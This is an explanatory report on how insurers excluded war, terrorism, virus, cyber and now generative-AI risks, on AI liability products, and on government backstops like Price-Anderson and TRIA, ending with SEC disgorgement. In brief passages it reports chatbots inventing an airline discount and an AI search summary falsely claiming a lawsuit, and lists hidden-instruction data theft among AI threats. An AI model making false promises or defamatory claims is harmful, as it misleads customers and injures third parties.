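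After aircraft had bombed cities in the Spanish Civil War, British insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war damage to property on land. The exclusion applied to hostilities "whether war be declared or not", but did not specify who could wage a war. In 1970 members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan Am jumbo jet, flew it to Cairo and blew it up after the passengers had escaped. The airline's property insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions for war, insurrection and similar events. In 1974 a US federal appeals court ruled against the insurers, because the hijackers were not acting for a government and the flight had been far from any fighting. They owed about $24 million. Aviation insurers now exclude hijacking by name, and airlines buy that coverage separately.

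After the Pan Am ruling, ordinary American policies still covered terrorism, and most insurers charged nothing extra for it. The attacks of September 11, 2001, caused insured losses of more than $30 billion. Reinsurers, which do not need state approval for their wording, began excluding terrorism when contracts came up for renewal that winter. Insurers then bore the whole risk, so ISO filed exclusions for their policies, and regulators in 45 states had approved them by early 2002. For most property damage, ISO's exclusion applied only if terrorism cost the whole industry more than $25 million, so small bombings remained covered. In November 2002, Congress overrode the exclusions as part of a federal program to share terrorism losses.

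The virus exclusion also followed a loss, though a much smaller one. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the Mandarin Oriental hotel group collected $16 million from its insurers for lost business. In 2006 ISO published a form that excludes loss "caused by or resulting from" any virus or bacterium capable of causing disease. By the time COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, 83% of American business-interruption policies had some exclusion for viruses or pandemics, according to a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.

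Many American businesses whose policies had no virus exclusion also lost in court. Their policies covered lost income only after "direct physical loss or damage" to property, and most judges held that closing a restaurant did not meet that condition. A minority disagreed. In December 2024, the North Carolina Supreme Court sided with a group of restaurants whose policies had no virus exclusion. On the same day, it ruled against a clothing retailer because the retailer's policy excluded contamination by viruses.

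In Britain, many small businesses had policies that expressly covered interruption caused by an infectious disease within a set distance, such as 25 miles. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, brought a test case against eight insurers on the policyholders' behalf. The outcome could affect up to 370,000 policyholders. The insurers argued that infections near a pub had not caused its losses, because the government would have closed every pub in the country even if that area had had no infections.

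The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in January 2021. It compared the cases of COVID-19 to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person's push was necessary, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. Each case was likewise a cause of the national restrictions, so local cases were enough to trigger the coverage. The insurers had sold protection against local outbreaks of food poisoning or Legionnaires' disease, but the ruling made them liable for some pandemic losses. London insurers had already published broad exclusions for communicable diseases in 2020.

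Courts considered the war exclusion again after the NotPetya cyberattack of June 2017. The malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software and damaged some 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at $1.4 billion. The American government blamed the Russian military. Merck's property insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, in peace or war. A New Jersey trial judge ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022, noting that the insurers had never changed the old wording to tell customers that it included cyberattacks. A state appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some involvement of military action. About $700 million of the claim was still in dispute when the parties settled, before New Jersey's highest court heard the case.

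In 2019, Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, told its insurers to make clear whether their policies covered or excluded cyber losses. In August 2022, between the two rulings, it required standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from March 31, 2023, to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the insurer and customer would decide whether a state was responsible, which can be hard to establish because governments often act through criminal groups. Big “I” reports that American insurers have since filed war exclusions that apply "regardless of the means used, including cyber means".

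Insurers followed much the same course with terrorism, viruses and cyberattacks. They covered the risk without charging for it, because nobody had thought about it when the policies were written. After a large claim, they noticed the risk, disputed some of the bills and rewrote the contracts. The rewriting took months for terrorism and three years for SARS, and Lloyd's rule on state-backed cyberattacks came five years after NotPetya. Nuclear risk was an exception, because insurers excluded it before it had cost them anything. AI falls somewhere in between, because it has already led to expensive lawsuits, but insurers began excluding it before any AI disaster and before any court had interpreted the new clauses.

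### The AI exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Verisk's three AI forms took effect in January 2026 and are optional for insurers. The descriptions below are based on Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses excluded if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
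| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some kinds of copyright infringement in advertisements. Under CG 40 48, the hotel would still be covered for the guest's allergic reaction, but not for a false statement by its chatbot that a rival hotel had bedbugs. CG 40 47 would exclude both claims.

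The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, noticed that such definitions do not distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it gets from others. A business could lose coverage because of AI inside software it bought for another purpose.

General liability policies were never meant to cover every loss that AI can cause. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot invented for a bereaved passenger, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Because the loss was purely financial, with no injury, property damage or defamation, a typical general liability policy would not have covered it even without an AI exclusion. Such mistakes fit more naturally under professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) insurance.

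In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American commercial insurer, also introduced an AI exclusion it calls "absolute" for E&O, directors and officers (D&O), and fiduciary liability insurance. D&O insurance covers executives when shareholders and others sue them, and fiduciary liability insurance covers those who manage employee benefit plans. The exclusion applies to any claim arising out of the actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI "by any person or entity". It also lists failures to detect someone else's AI-generated content, chatbots' promises, and a company's statements about its AI plans, according to the full text in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*.

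Read literally, the clause could apply to a firm that has never used AI. If an accountant fails to spot an invoice that a fraudster forged with AI, her client's claim may arise from her failure to detect AI-generated content. Berkley's definition of AI is also much wider than Verisk's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes a spam filter.

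Courts may not apply an exclusion as broadly as it is written. ISO introduced an "absolute" exclusion for pollution in the 1980s, and insurers later tried to use it against claims that few people would associate with pollution. In one case, a faulty furnace filled an Illinois building with carbon monoxide. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 1997 that the exclusion applied only to traditional environmental pollution, so the insurer had to defend the owners. Courts in other states have enforced the same clause literally. A company with Berkley's AI exclusion could therefore be covered for a claim in one state but not in another.

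### Approved exclusions and exclusions in use

State regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from coverage, according to a widely repeated statistic. It comes from an article in The Information, a technology news site, titled *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. PYMNTS's summary of the article applies the figure to requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, applies it to insurers in general and cites no source.

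Insuraviews, which collects insurance filings from every state, analyzed more than 40,000 forms filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. It found that regulators had approved over 41% of the generative AI exclusions and disapproved less than 1%, according to Big “I”. Many of the remaining filings were probably still pending, and regulators had approved more than 97% of the exclusions they had ruled on. These results don't necessarily conflict with The Information's figure, which may have left out pending requests or counted different insurers. By either measure, regulators rarely rejected an exclusion. When they did, their reasons included overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with new state AI laws.

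Approval does not show how many businesses have lost coverage. Lam told Jergler in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting Verisk's forms. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions right away and wanted them for future flexibility, according to aicentral. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times republished, that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Its filing is therefore weak evidence of its view of AI in particular.

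Before the forms took effect, George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. His company would benefit if they did, because it sells the coverage that businesses would then need. The insurance broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks are still "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude them, which suggests that exclusions had not yet reached most policies. Customers can also resist exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told leading insurers that it will recommend its clients use other insurers if they impose AI exclusions.

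A business whose new policy excludes AI may still have coverage under older ones. Many liability policies are "occurrence-based", meaning they cover injuries that happened while the policy was in force, even if the victim sues years later. If an AI system injured someone in 2024, the insurer may have to pay under its 2024 policy, and an AI exclusion added in 2026 might help the policyholder argue that the earlier policy covered AI.

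### AI coverage now on sale

While some insurers exclude AI, others sell coverage for it. According to PYMNTS, standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars.

The policies cover different things. Munich Re, which has sold AI insurance since 2018, backs performance guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. For example, a vendor might promise that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and agree to compensate a bank if it catches only 85%. Munich Re would then pay that compensation, up to a limit. Testudo's policy works more like ordinary liability insurance, covering financial losses from AI errors, defamation, copyright infringement, data leaks, injuries and property damage. Coalition, a cyber insurer, helps companies respond to deepfakes, but a company that wires money to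 a fraudster may have to claim for the stolen money under a separate crime policy.

Such policies could pay for many everyday errors, but large claims exceed their limits. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results falsely said that the state's attorney general had sued the company. That amount is over twice the highest of those limits.

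In May 2026, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The threats included hallucination, deepfake fraud and data theft through instructions hidden in a document. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged whether public materials showed that the insurer covered the threat, excluded it or left the matter unclear. They found a position for only 461 combinations, of which 52.7% were covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded.

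The paper treats 52.7% as an upper limit on the share of threats that actual contracts would cover, because its coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. The figure therefore doesn't show that insurance covers about half of AI risk. The percentages also depend on which products the paper included. It used 14 kinds of AI coverage but only six kinds of exclusion, and gave a startup's policy the same weight as Verisk's forms, which any insurer using ISO wording could adopt. Because the coders read Verisk's forms narrowly, they counted them as excluding only three threats, compared with 39 for Berkley's exclusion.

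The map is more useful for showing what insurers choose to cover. Eight products cover hallucination, but none covers "shadow AI", which is employees' use of AI tools without their employer's permission. Coverage does not closely follow reported harms. A companion study of 3,054 incidents found none caused by model drift, although seven products cover it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and three products cover it. Drift may be underreported, since a model that slowly gets worse seldom makes the news. But drift also suits insurers, because a vendor can measure a model's accuracy and guarantee a certain level of it.

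### What frontier AI developers hold

Companies that build the most capable models find it harder to get coverage than companies that use them. Testudo announced before its launch that it would not yet insure generative AI developers, or vendors that adapt large general-purpose models into their own products. It reasoned that these companies already had technology errors and omissions (E&O) policies.

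The biggest developers have the usual corporate policies, including general liability and cyber insurance, brokers told the Wall Street Journal. The developers have not published their coverage limits. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, citing people familiar with the policy, though another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of such a settlement, if the policy applied to it.

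Lewin-Smith says that the largest developers are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of coverage, but that nobody sells it. Small policies are still useful to them, because a developer can show investors and regulators that an outside insurer has examined its models and put some money at risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud have also taken on some of their customers' risks by promising to cover certain copyright claims against businesses that use their models. Leung and colleagues classify these promises as contractual indemnities, not insurance, because no insurer has pooled the risk or set aside capital for it. Such a promise protects a customer only if the developer can pay.

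Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. AI developers may have a weaker defense because their models help create the content, according to a Moody's report that Hindustan Times cites.

### Whether an exclusion shows that a risk is too dangerous

LaPorte argues that when experienced insurers drop a risk together, they reveal "where the loss is concentrating." But he also says insurers exclude AI because they have almost no loss history for it and cannot price it. If that is true, they are poorly placed to know where the losses are concentrating. LaPorte's employer sells cybersecurity software, which he recommends as part of the solution.

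An exclusion is weaker evidence that a technology is extremely dangerous if insurers often exclude less dangerous technologies too. Suppose one new technology in ten is extremely dangerous, and insurers exclude 90% of those. Suppose they also exclude 70% of the others, because they lack data on those as well. Out of 100 new technologies, they will exclude 9 extremely dangerous ones and 63 others. Knowing that insurers have excluded a technology then raises the chance that it is extremely dangerous from 10% to only 12.5% (9 in 72). If insurers excluded just 10% of the less dangerous technologies, it would raise the chance to 50%.

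Exclusions are common, though nobody knows the real percentages. Insuraviews found about 15,000 exclusions, filed in less than four months, on subjects from mold to human trafficking. Seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the AI exclusions, and Insuraviews' analysts saw signs that insurers were sharing forms and were influenced by ISO. Insurers that adopt the same text have not necessarily each made their own judgment about AI.

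Umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has reached its limit, accounted for about 40% of the AI exclusions and 37% of exclusions on all subjects (some 5,500 of 15,000). Insuraviews' analysts took the AI share as a sign that insurers were protecting themselves against the largest claims first, but the similar share across all subjects shows that the pattern is not specific to AI.

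Insurers worry about AI. AIG told regulators that generative AI claims would probably increase, and a study by the broker Gallagher found that AI lawsuits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is large partly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021. Carrier Management notes that the study uses data from Testudo. The most common claims involved patents, copyright and privacy. These claims give insurers a good reason to be careful with AI, but they are not evidence about mass deaths or a loss of human control.

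Some insurers exclude a risk from one policy but are still willing to discuss it elsewhere. Chubb, which obtained approval for AI exclusions, tells customers in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* to treat AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils" rather than a separate niche. War is a clearer example. Ordinary property policies exclude it, yet in 2026 Ajit Jain of Berkshire Hathaway said the company would insure ships in the Strait of Hormuz against war at the right price, according to Alan Gray's *Weekly Articles*.

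Coverage is equally weak evidence that a technology is safe. Insurers covered terrorism under ordinary policies at no extra charge until September 2001. An insurer that sells a $5 million AI policy will lose at most $5 million on it, plus any legal costs it has agreed to pay on top, whether the accident costs $10 million or $10 billion. To set a premium, it needs to know how often losses will reach $5 million, but it can largely ignore how far they might exceed that amount.

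## How governments cover what private insurers exclude

An insurer that sold a $5 million policy pays only $5 million after a $10 billion accident. The rest falls on the firm that caused the accident, and the victims bear whatever the firm can't pay. For nuclear accidents and terrorism, governments have set a fixed order in which several parties pay, which insurers call layering. In the textbook version, the responsible firm pays first, up to a set amount, followed by its private insurers, then a pool funded by the whole industry, and finally the state.

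The state comes last in the textbook order because it can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt over decades, from taxes or a charge on the industry. A private insurer must have the money before the disaster, and the expense of keeping it ready is why the $10 billion layer described earlier cost nine times its expected loss. Real schemes depart from the textbook order, which affects how much victims receive and who has a reason to prevent the accident.

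### Nuclear accidents: the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers were excluding nuclear accidents from ordinary policies. At first, reactor owners bought $60 million of private insurance, the government promised another $500 million in coverage, and the Act capped liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's coverage with a charge on reactor operators, and by 1982 it had done so for all large reactors.

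The Act channels liability, meaning that it makes the reactor's owner responsible for all of the public's claims. Suppose a valve fails because its manufacturer used the wrong steel, and radiation escapes. Under ordinary law, the neighbors might have to sue the manufacturer, the engineers who installed the valve and the utility that owns the reactor, while each blamed the others. Under Price-Anderson, the utility must assume all liability for court-awarded damages to the public. After a severe release, it must also give up most of its legal defenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

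Channeling also helps insurers. Without it, they might sell separate policies to the manufacturer, the engineers and the utility, and owe money on all three after one accident. But because the manufacturer does not pay the neighbors for damage, it has less reason to use the right steel unless the utility checks its work or writes penalties into the purchase contract.

Each large reactor site in the United States must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers will sell. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the reactors.

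If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator of a large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium, which is charged only after an accident. The operators share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. If a court finds that claims may exceed that sum, operators can owe a further 5%, which brings the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion.

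A $10 billion accident at a one-reactor site would therefore cost the private insurers $500 million and the reactor operators $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. Operators whose reactors were not involved in the accident would owe the same amount per reactor as the one whose reactor failed. The federal government would owe nothing. Operators have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so they could take more than four years to pay in full, and victims might have to wait for compensation.

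The retrospective premium spares operators the cost of keeping capital ready. If investors wanted 8% a year to back the pool's $15 billion, operators would pay $1.2 billion a year, or $12.6 million per reactor, even if no accident ever happened. But operators may be short of money just when the premium falls due. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time. American operators in the same position would owe up to $24.7 million a year for each reactor while it earned nothing. One possible safeguard, raised in testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002, is to make companies prepay or reserve for these premiums before they can take over a reactor's license. The pool also shrinks as reactors leave it, and losing 20 would remove about $3.2 billion.

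Operators have never had to pay a retrospective premium. The largest claims under the Act followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when private insurers had $140 million of coverage available. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and settled a class action over economic losses. The NRC reports that they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The private insurance worked after a fairly small accident, but nobody has yet tried to collect billions of dollars from the operators.

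Above the $16.3 billion cap, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims, who have no right to a particular sum. An older version of the statute, reproduced in the Environmental Law Reporter, committed Congress to "thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it deemed necessary. The Supreme Court relied partly on that commitment when it upheld the cap in 1978. The current Act sets out special procedures for a vote, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it does not specify where the money would come from.

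The Fukushima accident, in which three reactors released radiation at once, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the operators' pool would pay separately for each of the three reactors. If the damage also reached $90 billion, Congress would have to decide whether and how to cover the remaining $42 billion.

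Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal government still provides coverage for reactors below 100 megawatts. Their owners need at most $74 million of insurance under the rules in force in early 2025, and the government pays for damage above the required insurance until the total reaches $560 million. Congress designed the Act as a temporary measure to get the industry started, according to *How the Price-Anderson Act Failed the Nuclear Industry*. In 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

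### Terrorism: the federal backstop

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), private insurers still write the policies, and the federal government reinsures them. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism coverage, but customers can decline it, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) reports that between about 60% and nearly 80% of customers buy it, depending on the measure. Insurers pay no upfront premium for the federal reinsurance.

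Suppose a truck bomb causes $10 billion in insured damage, and five insurers owe $2 billion each. The Treasury secretary must first certify the bombing as an act of terrorism, which requires losses of more than $5 million. The whole industry's terrorism losses for the year must also exceed $200 million, the program's trigger. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the lines of insurance that the program covers. If each insurer collects $4 billion in such premiums, its deductible is $800 million. The Treasury repays 80% of the remaining $1.2 billion, so each insurer bears:

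$800 million + 20% × $1.2 billion = $1.04 billion

Together the five insurers bear $5.2 billion and the Treasury $4.8 billion. In the following years, the Treasury must recover its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums across the country, a step known as recoupment. The amount depends on a benchmark for how much the industry should bear by itself. For 2026 the benchmark is $58.7 billion, according to Insurance Business' *How 9/11 rewired American insurance*, or the total insured loss if that is lower:

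recoupment = 140% × (benchmark − losses borne by insurers) = 1.4 × ($10 billion − $5.2 billion) = $6.72 billion

Before interest, the Treasury would therefore collect $1.92 billion more than it had paid. For an attack of this size, TRIA works like an expensive emergency loan, which businesses repay even if they never bought terrorism coverage. The amount the Treasury must recoup shrinks for much larger attacks and falls to zero once insurers have borne $58.7 billion themselves. The Treasury may still choose to recover more through a surcharge of up to 3%.

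The program has an annual cap of $100 billion in insured losses. Neither the Treasury nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above the cap.

No attack has ever met the conditions for a federal payment. The Treasury did not certify even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. TRIA's record is therefore evidence about the supply of insurance, but it provides little evidence about how well the government would pay. The record on supply is good, since terrorism coverage became widely available and largely affordable after 2002. The Treasury estimates that insurers collected $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2023, somewhat more than September 11's insured losses of about $60 billion in today's money. But for the reasons Jaffee and Russell gave, insurers have not simply saved those premiums for the next attack.

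The program's largest gap is in covering nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks. These are the most likely to cause enormous losses, but commercial policies may effectively exclude them, and the Treasury reimburses insurers only for claims they have paid. TRIA also does not cover life or health insurance, so there might be few claims for the government to share after a biological attack that killed thousands of people but destroyed no buildings.

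The government also requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the government repeat this exercise for severe AI risks.

TRIA was supposed to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up capacity. Congress has extended it four times, once after letting it lapse for 12 days, and it now expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034. The House bill would also raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 and require the Treasury to announce when it begins considering an attack for certification (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on September 28 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism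 Insurance Backstop*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and they did not appear to have done so by early December.

### Pool Re in Britain

Britain charges for its terrorism backstop in advance. After an IRA bomb badly damaged the City of London in April 1992, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and the following year insurers and the government set up a mutual reinsurer called Pool Re. Insurers pay the first part of each loss and buy reinsurance from Pool Re for the rest. Pool Re saves part of the premiums in a fund and also buys its own reinsurance. If its money runs out, the Treasury lends it whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums.

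As an illustration, if an attack caused a $10 billion loss, insurers might pay $300 million, Pool Re's fund and reinsurance might pay $8 billion, and the Treasury might lend the remaining $1.7 billion. In the United States, insurers and taxpayers would have to raise the full $10 billion after the attack. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims, mostly for IRA bombs in the 1990s, without borrowing from the Treasury.

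Pool Re's cover has also had gaps. After the London Bridge attack of 2017, police closed Borough Market for days, and undamaged businesses there lost income that their terrorism insurance did not cover. Parliament changed the law in 2019 to let Pool Re reinsure such losses.

### Whether the schemes subsidize danger

Economists have long objected that schemes like these create moral hazard. Sheila McDonald of the National Taxpayers' Union told the Multinational Monitor (1986) that nuclear companies would take the most care if they had to pay for all the damage they caused. If their liability is capped, the public in effect gives them free insurance against damage above the cap.

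Estimates of what that insurance is worth vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $21.7 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, which it considered less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. For today's 95 reactors, these estimates imply a total of between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year, without adjusting for inflation.

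The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $100 billion. About $83.7 billion of the damage would be above the cap, so the free insurance is worth:

$83.7 billion / 100,000 = $837,000 per reactor per year

If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the answer is $8.4 million, and if it is 1 in a million, $84,000. American reactors have run for fewer than 10,000 reactor-years in total, too short a record to show which probability is right.

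These figures also leave out the cost of capital. A private insurer that had to keep $83.7 billion available, at a cost of 8% a year, would need to collect $6.7 billion annually, or about $70 million per reactor. It could charge less if the same capital also backed unrelated risks, but probably still far more than $837,000. A subsidy that costs taxpayers little on average can therefore save the industry a great deal.

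Defenders of the cap reply that there would be no nuclear industry without it. The industry's trade association told the Supreme Court that utilities might "refrain from completing pending projects" if they lost the limit, according to the Multinational Monitor. The association had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Congressional Research Service also judges that the limits were crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s. Even if reactors would not get built without the cap, whether they are worth the subsidy depends on the value of the electricity and on the alternatives.

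A stronger argument for federal protection is that it helps victims get paid. In the 1980s the GAO, the audit office of Congress, defended protection for the contractors that run government nuclear sites partly because an accident might bankrupt the responsible company and leave the public unpaid. Unlimited liability has the same weakness at a commercial reactor. If a utility worth $10 billion causes $100 billion in damage, its victims can collect at most $10 billion from it, and they may have to compete with its other creditors for that money, whereas Price-Anderson would give them $16.3 billion.

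Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, extends this argument to how careful firms are. A firm's ability to pay already limits its liability, so a cap well above that limit, combined with compulsory insurance, need not make the firm more careless. This holds if the firm's premiums reflect its own risk, which under Price-Anderson they mostly do not. With unlimited liability, the $10 billion utility could lose everything it owned. Under the Act, its retrospective premium is at most $166 million per reactor, the same maximum as for every other operator. The cap with pooled funding is much better for victims than unlimited liability, but it removes most of the penalty a careless owner would otherwise face.

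Owners still face other penalties. A serious accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and the owner must clean up the site. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to carry insurance for that work, now at least $1.06 billion per site. The NRC can also order an unsafe plant to shut down before an accident happens. Such powers matter especially for the Department of Energy's contractors, who pay none of the damages from an accident. The department covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion for an accident in the United States. The law instead allows the department to fine contractors that break safety rules, and their employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowing and willful violations.

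Free reinsurance probably does less to discourage precautions against terrorism, because a building's owner has little influence over whether terrorists attack. But it may affect where people build. If the Treasury recovers the cost of an attack on a Manhattan tower through a surcharge on every commercial policy in the country, a warehouse owner in Nebraska helps pay for the risk of the tower's location. The law allows the surcharge to vary by area, which could reduce this effect. Congress could also charge insurers premiums in advance, as Pool Re does.

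Terrorism coverage might survive without TRIA, though the program's supporters suggest otherwise. About a quarter of standalone terrorism policies in 2024 were outside the program, so insurers sell some coverage without federal help. But those policies may cover risks that are easier to insure, and the Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain whether coverage would stay available and affordable if the program ended.

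### Losses too large for any state

Both American schemes reach their limits well before the government would run out of money. The table shows who would have to pay for a $150 billion loss, assuming the deductibles of the insurers affected by the attack total $40 billion.

| Payer | Accident at one reactor | Terrorist attack |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $52 billion |
| Reactor operators | $15.8 billion | None |
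| Federal government | None | $48 billion, of which it must recover $9.4 billion |
| Nobody | $133.7 billion | $50 billion |

Congress could choose to pay the amounts in the last row. American property and casualty insurers have roughly $1 trillion in capital to cover claims of every kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal government committed more than four times that much to relief. It borrowed most of the money and spent much of it replacing income that business-interruption insurers had refused to cover. The government could bear a loss that would have bankrupted the insurance industry, though its payments could not help the more than one million Americans who died.

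A government's ability to pay depends on the economy it taxes. Suppose it collects $5 trillion a year from an economy that produces $30 trillion, and a disaster cuts production in half. Its revenue falls to about $2.5 trillion just as its citizens need far more help. It can create more money, but that money has to buy food, medicine and building work in a country that produces half as much, so prices rise and each payment buys less. A small country struck by an earthquake can draw on foreign loans and reinsurance, but after a global disaster, potential lenders would face the same losses at home.

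Deaths also limit compensation. If a pandemic kills whole families, nobody is left to claim for some of the deaths, so the amount the state owes can fall as the number of dead rises.

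## How financial regulators deal with misconduct after losses occur

After a fraud, someone usually still has at least part of what the victims lost, and regulators and courts can order that person to give it back. A government helping hurricane victims has to find new money, because the storm destroyed what they owned. American regulators and courts have issued repayment orders in fraud cases often enough to show when they work.

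### A penny-stock fraud

Ongkaruck Sripetch of Los Angeles took part in frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, whose shares trade very cheaply. According to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC’s Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026), the SEC said he and his associates made $6.6 million in illicit profits by promoting shares and selling them before the price collapsed, a scheme traders call a "pump and dump".

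Suppose a promoter buys a million shares at 10 cents, spreads false news until the price reaches 50 cents, and sells them all. He makes $400,000. The price then falls to 5 cents, so the people who bought from him have lost $450,000. Other shareholders, who knew nothing about the fraud, may also have sold a million shares at 50 cents. Their buyers have lost another $450,000, but the promoter never received that money. Even if he hands over his whole profit, the victims get back only $400,000 of the $900,000 they lost.

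The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) often learns of misconduct from tips. In fiscal year 2025, it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals and filed 456 enforcement actions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). SEC investigators can subpoena bank and trading records. Before recommending charges, they normally send the suspect a "Wells notice", which describes the proposed charges and invites a reply. The SEC's commissioners then vote on whether to proceed.

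Most defendants settle with the SEC. If a defendant refuses and the SEC wants a civil penalty for fraud, the SEC must sue in federal court, because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that such defendants have a right to a jury. Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges. Its investigation may run at the same time as the SEC's, and Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to keep what they tell each agency consistent.

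Sripetch pleaded guilty to selling unregistered securities and received a 21-month prison sentence. In the SEC's civil case, he consented to a judgment against him but disputed how much he should pay. The SEC asked for over $4.1 million in disgorgement, according to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*. The court ordered him to pay more than $3 million, including interest, Newsday (2026) reports. His appeals ended at the Supreme Court in June 2026, almost six years after the SEC sued him.

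After winning a disgorgement order, the SEC still has to collect the money and get it to investors. An administrator typically uses trading records and claim forms to work out what each person lost. If there is $3 million to distribute and the proven losses are $12 million, an investor who lost $8,000 receives $2,000. Since 2002 the SEC has been able to add civil penalties to the money it distributes to investors. Otherwise, penalties go to the Treasury. Disgorged money can also go to the Treasury if finding the victims would cost more than they would receive.

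The SEC can also use a conviction or injunction to bar someone from the securities industry, in what it calls a follow-on proceeding. It brought 47 of these in fiscal year 2026, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) counts 113 and describes a sharp increase, but 66 of those were cases against companies that had not filed their reports on time. Without those cases, follow-on proceedings fell by about a third.

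### When the wrongdoer is a broker

Sripetch's case did not go through FINRA, but the earlier example, in which a broker's deception cost a retired client $20,000, usually would.

FINRA might discover the deception through the client's complaint or a routine examination of the firm. It is moving some lower-risk firms from a four-year to a six-year examination cycle (FINRA, 2026), so a complaint may well come first. FINRA can require the firm and the broker to hand over documents and testify, and can bar anyone who refuses. But it cannot subpoena outsiders, such as the broker's bank.

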